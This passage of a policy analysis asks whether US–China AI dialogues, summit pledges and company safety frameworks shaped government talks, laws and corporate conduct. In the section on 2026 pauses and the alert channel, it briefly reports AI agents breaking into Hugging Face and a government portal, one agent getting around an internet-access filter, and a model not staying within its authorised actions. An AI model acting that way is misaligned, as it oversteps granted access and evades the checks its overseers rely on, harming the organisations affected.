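The order of events and the wording both fit the claim that the experts influenced the leaders, but neither is strong evidence. There are few short ways to say that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and the American government already held that view, so it didn't need Brookings to suggest it. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and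 Russia to make a similar promise.

The dialogue could have mattered more in Beijing. China's foreign ministry depends heavily on outside experts, including those at another Tsinghua institute, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026). The experts in the dialogue therefore had a plausible route to Chinese officials. But the organisers don't name an official who took up the experts' understanding, and the two governments were discussing the subject themselves. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that they worked on nuclear command and control in 2024.

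The teams also produced a glossary of AI terms, which might have given officials a common vocabulary. At the Munich meeting in February 2024 they discussed the first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than writing shared ones. A government that used one of these definitions would be using its own, so its wording would be weak evidence that the talks had influenced it. The glossary could still help negotiators notice when they mean different things by the same word.

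Participants can also carry ideas between unofficial talks and governments. Two of the American participants, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, had worked in government before they joined the dialogue, so they brought official experience to the unofficial talks. Better evidence that the talks influenced the governments would be a participant who later negotiated for one of them, as Zarif and Talwar did over Iran.

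In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast he recorded with Hass, Edelman made only modest claims for the dialogue. He said that such talks let experts explore ideas that officials rarely have time to develop themselves, while governments keep "total deniability". If he is right, a successful dialogue may leave little public record, because officials can use an idea without saying where they got it. The lack of a record is therefore only weak evidence that officials took no ideas from the dialogue.

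The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 offer a better test, because preparing them was one of the dialogue's aims. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department's office for emerging technology. China sent its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania instead of its arms control department. Hass called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. He was an informed outsider, not in government at the time, but if he is right, five years of unofficial talks had not helped the governments agree even on the agenda.

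### Why official talks stopped and resumed

The two governments held no more formal talks on AI risks for two years. Asia Society says this was mainly because the generalist diplomats and security officials who ran the Geneva channel had neither technical expertise nor authority over frontier models. A simpler explanation is that Donald Trump replaced Biden in January 2025 and had little reason to continue his predecessor's project.

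The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue ran continuously from 2019 to 2026, so it can't by itself explain why official talks began in 2024, lapsed, and resumed in 2026. It could still have influenced what officials discussed once they had decided to talk.

After Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. The newsletter aisafetychina reports in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. In September, Kimmel still found few details of what the governments planned.

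According to Asia Society, the AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations that Bessent was leading. This may explain why a finance minister became the main American spokesman on the dialogue.

Another explanation is the arrival of models that were much better at hacking. In May, a month after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, Bessent expected similar leaps from Google and OpenAI, and his department was working with the eleven largest American banks to fix their security flaws, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the talks with China would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and he doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI. An American official has a motive to mention his country's lead, but Bessent was close to the decision, and the reasons he gave were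 new technology and relative power.

Chinese experts wanted official talks before Mythos appeared. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them at Davos in January 2026, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich in February. These appeals may have made Beijing more willing to accept talks, but similar appeals in 2025 had not restarted them.

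### What did experts think the governments could agree on?

Unofficial talks can also prepare an agreement by finding subjects on which both governments could make progress. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for such subjects in existing documents from both countries. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

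The team collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Researchers read them line by line in the original language and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each covered. Two authors then independently graded how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their differences by discussion.

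| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licences and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

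The broad grades leave out some important differences. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong agreement about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons within the category of dangerous capabilities. But a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft and removed the reference from a later one. AI systems that copy themselves or escape human control came up much more often in the American documents than in the Chinese ones.

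The American evidence also went out of date quickly. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The authors acknowledge this and point to policies that continued under Trump, such as chip controls and work on international standards. Their method shows that two governments describe a problem in similar terms, but that does not give them a reason to negotiate about it. For example, each can require chatbots to be more transparent without the other's help.

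Kimmel asked people with experience of such talks what might work, and published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington. Seven respondents were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Six others worked on AI safety or took part in Track II dialogues about it. Each person gave twelve possible topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress and one for how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks. Some of the topics came from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues.

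Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about what was feasible. The former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, which were nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about almost everything. Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI models could make worse;
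- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

Both groups were so small that if one of the seven officials changed a rating from 1 to 5, the officials' average would rise by 0.57 points. Kimmel recruited people through his own contacts and, for the Track II group, through referrals, so neither group is a random sample. He had no separate group of Chinese officials, whose views on feasibility matter just as much. The officials may also have rated nuclear risk highly because they knew that Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement on it.

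The gap between the groups is still plausible. People who give their time to unofficial dialogues probably believe in them more than most, while former negotiators have watched talks fail. Kimmel mentions the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi not to hack for trade secrets for commercial gain. It didn't last, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended. If current officials share these former negotiators' doubts, many ideas from Track II meetings will never reach official negotiations.

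According to Asia Society, American officials, including those at the government's AI testing centre, have not seriously engaged with China's AI safety researchers. Asia Society considers these researchers the most likely source of the expertise and trust that official talks will need, so by its account most of the preparation has yet to happen.

### An alert channel without agreed triggers

At their September meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called their dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree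 to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Trump's officials prefer the term, so the most visible change in vocabulary did not come from the experts' glossary.

The channel itself has a closer link to the unofficial talks. On 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in China, Xiao Qian proposed that the two countries create ways to communicate about AI incidents. She is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre and has spoken publicly about the dialogue alongside Edelman. She also suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation. In November, according to The Straits Times, Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Two of Xiao's proposals had appeared in official plans within six months.

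But Xiao was not the only person with these ideas. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested incident reports, crisis communication and early warnings. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and the American and Chinese militaries have one too. Negotiators who wanted a modest result for a summit could easily have thought of an alert channel themselves.

By September they also had urgent reasons to want one. In July nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked the technology analyst Paul Triolo what might trigger an alert. He suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which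 closely matches both incidents.

The July attack may well explain why the governments acted on Xiao's idea in September. This would fit Capie's finding that officials adopt ideas from unofficial meetings when events make them look for new ones. The incidents look like a stronger cause than Xiao's proposal, since the governments could have copied an existing hotline without hearing from her, but might not have acted on her proposal alone. The attack can't explain the agreement to hold talks, which came two months before it, and it can't have given Xiao her idea.

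When the governments announced the channel, they didn't say what would count as a serious incident. Triolo told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its big AI companies to report incidents to their own government. The two governments would then have to agree on when to share those reports with each other. That agreement may take a while, because Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on disclosure of information. On 17 November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

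A working hotline is also useless if nobody answers. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese spy balloon, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on the military hotline. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call. The side whose AI system has gone wrong may prefer to keep quiet, too.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The second version would leave AI free to make many smaller decisions.

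VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version appears in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary didn't mention limits on military systems either. The Czech news report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. By late November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

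The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by 2024 that AI weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. The American military already had a similar rule, as it did for nuclear weapons. A Pentagon directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012.

In May, Sun Chenghao, another expert at the Tsinghua centre, had recommended a different next step. He wanted to extend the understanding on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi did neither, and instead extended the principle to ordinary military operations. This is slight evidence that they weren't following the Tsinghua experts' advice.

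### What the governments did not give up

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to Reuters, carried by AsiaOne. The dispute over chips remained unresolved after the meeting, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Bessent said that America must stay ahead and that its lead was unrelated to the agreement on human involvement.

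Trump was inconsistent about AI rules. After the summit he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times story by Frudd (2026). VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also told the Shenzhen summit that "we have to watch it". He might accept an understanding with China while rejecting worldwide rules, but he has not said what the moderate regulations would be.

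Neither government broke a promise by continuing to compete, since neither had promised to stop. Rivals can also want a hotline because they are competing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But so far neither government has publicly delayed a model, accepted inspectors or given up a weapon because of these agreements. Any of those would be step 4 on the four-step scale.

Trump and Xi expect to meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they publish a threshold for alerts and each name an office to receive them, the channel will have rules and staff. Xiao has proposed joint exercises on AI incidents. If the governments adopted a threshold that experts had first worked out in such an exercise, that would be better evidence that the unofficial talks had influenced them than anything in the record so far.

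## Have companies kept the safety promises they made at summits?

The promises that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are unusually easy to check, because the signers were listed and each had to publish a document by a deadline. It is also possible to test roughly whether signing led companies to publish, because some signers already had such a document, most didn't, and a few similar companies never signed.

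### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. In the text, which AGORA reproduces, the companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models, to be accountable for doing so, and to be open about it with outsiders, including governments. Each would decide how much risk was too much, check its models against that threshold and explain how it would keep them below it. It would publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

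In their strictest promise, the companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risks below a threshold. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. Companies may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

At the earlier Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI safety institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

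### Who published a framework, and when?

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public list of the frameworks, titled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 the list had twelve entries, all from companies that had signed the Seoul text.

| Signer | When it joined | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 |
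| Google | May 2024 | May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit |
| Naver | May 2024 | Summer 2024 |
| Magic | Later | Summer 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft in February 2025, full version in August 2025 |
| Nvidia | Later | By March 2025 |
| IBM, Samsung | May 2024 | Related documents, but no framework for severe risks by December 2025 |
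| Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | None by December 2025 |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | Later | None by December 2025 |
| Mistral AI, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |

Three companies had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there did not produce them. Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments drew on these three frameworks, and Anthropic had developed the earliest with METR. Google may have timed its framework for the summit, but it must have started writing it before anyone signed.

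Of the other thirteen original signers, seven published something by the end of February 2025, six of them in February, the month of the Paris summit. If each of the seven had picked a month at random from June 2024 through February 2025, the chance of six or more picking February would be about 1 in 84,000. The deadline almost certainly affected when these companies published.

It is harder to say whether these companies would have published safety frameworks without the Seoul pledge. Laws in Europe and California have since required the largest developers to have them, so Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would probably have needed one by early 2026 anyway. The pledge may have led those four to publish up to a year earlier. Cohere and G42 are smaller and might not have written one without the pledge.

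The other six original signers missed the deadline and still had not published a framework by December 2025. Neither had two of the later signers, 01.AI and MiniMax, which brought the total to eight of the twenty. All three Chinese signers, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, were among the eight, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

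More recent evidence covers only two of the eight. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai and Mistral had still not published a framework. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires companies to give regulators a framework, so it may have one that outsiders can't read, but that would not meet the Seoul promise to publish. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The statement goes much further than the Seoul text, but signing it did not commit Z.ai to produce a specific document by a set date.

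### Did signing make the difference?

Of the nine companies in the index, five of the seven signers have a framework, and the two that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, do not. Three of those five had a framework before Seoul. Excluding them narrows the gap to two of four signers, Meta and xAI, compared with neither of the two non-signers.

Even this smaller gap may have more to do with nationality than with signing. Both non-signers, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, are Chinese, and the one Chinese signer in the index, Z.ai, has no framework either. On safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the signers that had published nothing the same grades as the non-signers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-minus, and Mistral and DeepSeek each got an F.

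A broader study of China found similar results. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it found published safety results for only 31 of them. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Two of the nine developers have signed the Seoul commitments, Z.ai at the summit and MiniMax later. The companies may have run tests without publishing them, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American firms.

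Three Chinese companies made the pledge in Seoul but didn't write a safety framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit that had not signed the pledge, published one with Concordia AI in July 2025 as a model for other developers.

Outside China, nearly every company training frontier models signed, so a good comparison with non-signatories is hardly possible. The timing is therefore the best evidence that Seoul had an effect. It suggests that about six companies published a framework they would otherwise have published later or not at all. That effect is step 2 on the four-step scale.

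### What is in the frameworks?

A company can meet the deadline with a document that commits it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken mainly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that these standards are demanding for a young industry. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores.

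Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. They found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Under the Seoul text, thresholds should make it possible to tell when a model has crossed them, but words such as "severe" or "acceptable" are too vague for that.

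METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which companies' frameworks contain conditions for stopping. Nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. The strictest Seoul promise covers both, and by the end of 2025 only six of the twenty signers had a published framework that did the same: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Three of the six had a framework before Seoul.

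The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026, four of those six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute's index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

### The White House pledges of 2023

Companies had begun making similar promises to the American government before Seoul. Seven agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, eight more companies followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and label content made by AI.

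Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. They then searched for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with the whole team.

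OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had only five months to act. The average was 53%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The individual company scores average 17%, although the paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. The 92% average for labelling AI content is inflated because companies that make no images or audio automatically got full marks.

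These scores measure what companies disclosed. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. A company with a low score may therefore have kept its promise without publishing the evidence.

A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed a company's behavior. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already fit the first group's business better. They want future pledges to require reports that show whether companies did anything because they had signed.

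### When keeping a promise costs something

Even delaying a finished product until its safety report is ready can lose a company customers to a rival. Several companies have released models without waiting for a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI published its report on Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model in July 2025.

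It is hard to prove that any of these was a breach. The Seoul signers promised to assess their models before releasing them and to report publicly on what the models can do, but they set no deadline for the reports. They also limited the promises to frontier models, so companies can dispute which models are covered. Requiring the reports on the day of release would have prevented most of the dispute.

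In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems, meaning that a developer that stops alone may lose ground without making the world safer. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. METR had helped with the original policy, and its policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk rises gradually and nobody calls a halt.

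Anthropic announced and explained the change, as the Seoul text requires when a company alters its approach. But if that is enough, a signer can withdraw the most important promise in the text by publishing its reasons. Anthropic's reason is also the one game theory would predict for a promise of restraint between rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. All three would want other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that none of them has defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

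### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to that incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident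 in additional safeguards.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In July the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which described halting outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspending its riskier training environments for several weeks.

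These decisions are the strongest evidence of costly restraint so far. A company that shelves a finished model gives up revenue, and OpenAI's case would count as step 4 if a summit had caused it. But the companies cited security failures and missing safeguards, not a promise made in Seoul, and they paused soon after the incidents. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since agents that attack other organisations can lead to lawsuits and government investigations. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after dropping its promise to pause, so it evidently didn't need the promise in order to act.

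The frameworks may still have played a part. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, released in September as GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level in hacking. It paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The written threshold seems to have prompted this pause, but OpenAI published the first version of the framework five months before Seoul, so the summit at most made the framework harder to abandon.

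On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model, reserving its most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. This is compatible with the Seoul promise, which forbids a release only if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough, but outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's own judgement that its safeguards were sufficient.

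### New promises in the autumn

On 9 November 2026 seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed another text at the invitation of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), they agreed to disclose known risks and to plan ways of interrupting their models. The French announcement included no penalties. It also had no timetable, whereas the Seoul text had set a deadline, which Mistral had already missed.

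The White House accord of 29 September is more specific about how companies should run themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Donald Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He promised to name someone to oversee it, and five days later he put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

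All six signers already had a safety framework, so the accord does not reach the companies that ignored the Seoul deadline. It does address a weakness in the frameworks, since Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve contained nothing on internal audits. Some of the terms will be easy for some signers to meet. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had said earlier in September that they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI now appoints an external auditor that can publish its findings, that would be better evidence that the accord changed something.

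## Has the wording of summit statements reached laws and standards?

A company can abandon a promise it made at a summit, but not a legal obligation. Since 2024, the European Union, South Korea, California and New York have adopted binding rules for the most capable AI models, and parts of these rules resemble the summit statements. Legislators may have borrowed from the statements, or both the statements and the laws may draw on earlier work by companies and researchers.

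The best textual evidence that a summit statement influenced a law or standard is a citation of the statement as a source, either in the text itself or by its drafters. Copied wording is almost as good if the wording is unusual. Similar requirements in different words are weak evidence. Even a citation doesn't show whether the drafters would have imposed the same duty without the summit.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, can't have borrowed from the pledges made at the Seoul summit, because EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened. But the code of practice that experts later wrote to spell out the Act's requirements could have drawn on them.

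### Two phrases, side by side

Two phrases to follow are the Bletchley Declaration's concern about losing control of AI and the Seoul promise to set thresholds at which risks would be "deemed intolerable".

| Text | On how much risk is too much | On losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | – | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Seoul company pledges, May 2024 | "would be deemed intolerable" | – |
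| EU AI Act, recital 110, 2024 | – | The same words as Bletchley |
| EU code of practice, second draft, winter 2024–25 | "would be considered unacceptable" | "inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI" |
| EU code of practice, final text, July 2025 | "determined to be acceptable" | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
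| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Grades risks by use, scale and level of intelligence | "prevent loss of control" |

### How Bletchley reached EU law

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act is the clearest case of summit wording entering a law. The Bletchley declaration warned of "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The recital repeats these fourteen words exactly, though it attributes the concern to "international approaches" and doesn't name Bletchley. The EU had signed the declaration, and negotiators reached a political deal on the Act in December 2023, five weeks after the summit.

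A recital explains a law and imposes no duty by itself. Recital 110 had an effect through the code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The final version of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every company signing the chapter must assess. Loss of control is one of them, and the chapter cites recital 110 among the reasons for the list.

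But a mention in Recital 110 did not guarantee a place on that list. The recital also mentions discrimination, which was one of five selected risks in an earlier version by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but the final list leaves it out. Something besides the recital must have kept loss of control on the list, probably the choice of drafters. Bengio chaired one of the working groups, and he would surely have raised the subject even if the Bletchley summit had never happened.

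Much of the rest of recital 110 comes from another unenforced text, the voluntary Hiroshima code for AI developers, which the G7 countries published in October 2023. The code lists the risk that AI could lower barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use", with a comma missing after "design". The recital has the same words and the same missing comma. The G7 had taken the list from promises that companies made at the White House that July, which included the comma. So a phrase from a company pledge entered EU law within a year, through the G7 code.

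The code's second draft also acknowledged such texts openly. One consideration in choosing risks was whether they were recognised in major international documents, such as the Hiroshima code, reports from the UN and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and the interim International AI Safety Report. Governments had commissioned the safety report at Bletchley, so the draft cited the summit's work, though not its declaration.

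### What happened to "deemed intolerable"

The Seoul signers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", in the text that AGORA reproduces. Under the second draft of the EU code, companies would define a tier at which each risk "would be considered unacceptable, potentially in the absence of" safeguards. The two sentences have the same structure, including the exception for safeguards. But the draft uses "unacceptable" rather than "intolerable", and in 2021 the EU was already using "unacceptable risk" for AI uses it planned to ban. "Intolerable" was also an older term, which British safety regulators were using about nuclear power stations in the 1980s.

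In the final code, companies may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The Seoul signers had promised to proceed only if the remaining risks "would stay below the thresholds". The two conditions are closely parallel, but the code uses none of the distinctive words from the Seoul promise.

A less prominent clause provides better evidence of borrowing. The Seoul text lets companies withhold information that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The second draft of the EU code allowed them to redact a report if the information would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to any societal benefit". Two drafters are very unlikely to have written that independently, so somebody working on the code probably consulted the Seoul text. One candidate is Nitarshan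 Rajkumar, a vice-chair of a working group, who had advised the British technology secretary on AI around the time of Bletchley.

The clause was later dropped, and Samwald and colleagues let companies remove material from published summaries "to protect sensitive commercial information" without requiring them to weigh this against any benefit to society. A weaker resemblance to the Seoul text did survive. The Seoul signers promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. Under the final code, a company must describe whether, and by what process, "input from external actors, including governments" influences its decision to proceed with a model.

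The clearest example of the code copying wording from the Seoul summit is an exemption from disclosure. The code would probably have had risk tiers even without the summit, because companies were already using them.

### Did companies get there first?

The main rival explanation is that summits and laws both copied companies' safety frameworks and the research behind them. The dates support this for thresholds. In September 2023, Anthropic tied its safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 let the company release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The Seoul promise, made five months later, has the same central idea, and Ritchie and colleagues write that the Seoul text drew on such frameworks.

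California's law fits the rival explanation best. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, three months before Seoul, would already have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Legislators wrote in the law's opening findings that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. They also cited an expert report that Newsom had requested, but did not cite either summit.

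Seoul may still have helped in ways that the wording of laws doesn't show. Its deadline seems to have led about six more companies to have a framework by early 2025. A legislature can more easily describe something as best practice when most of the industry does it, and companies have less reason to fight a law that requires what they already do. Testing this would take evidence from Californian legislators or lobbyists about why opposition to SB 53 was weaker than opposition to SB 1047. The earlier bill also exposed companies to much more legal risk, which could explain the difference even if Seoul had no effect.

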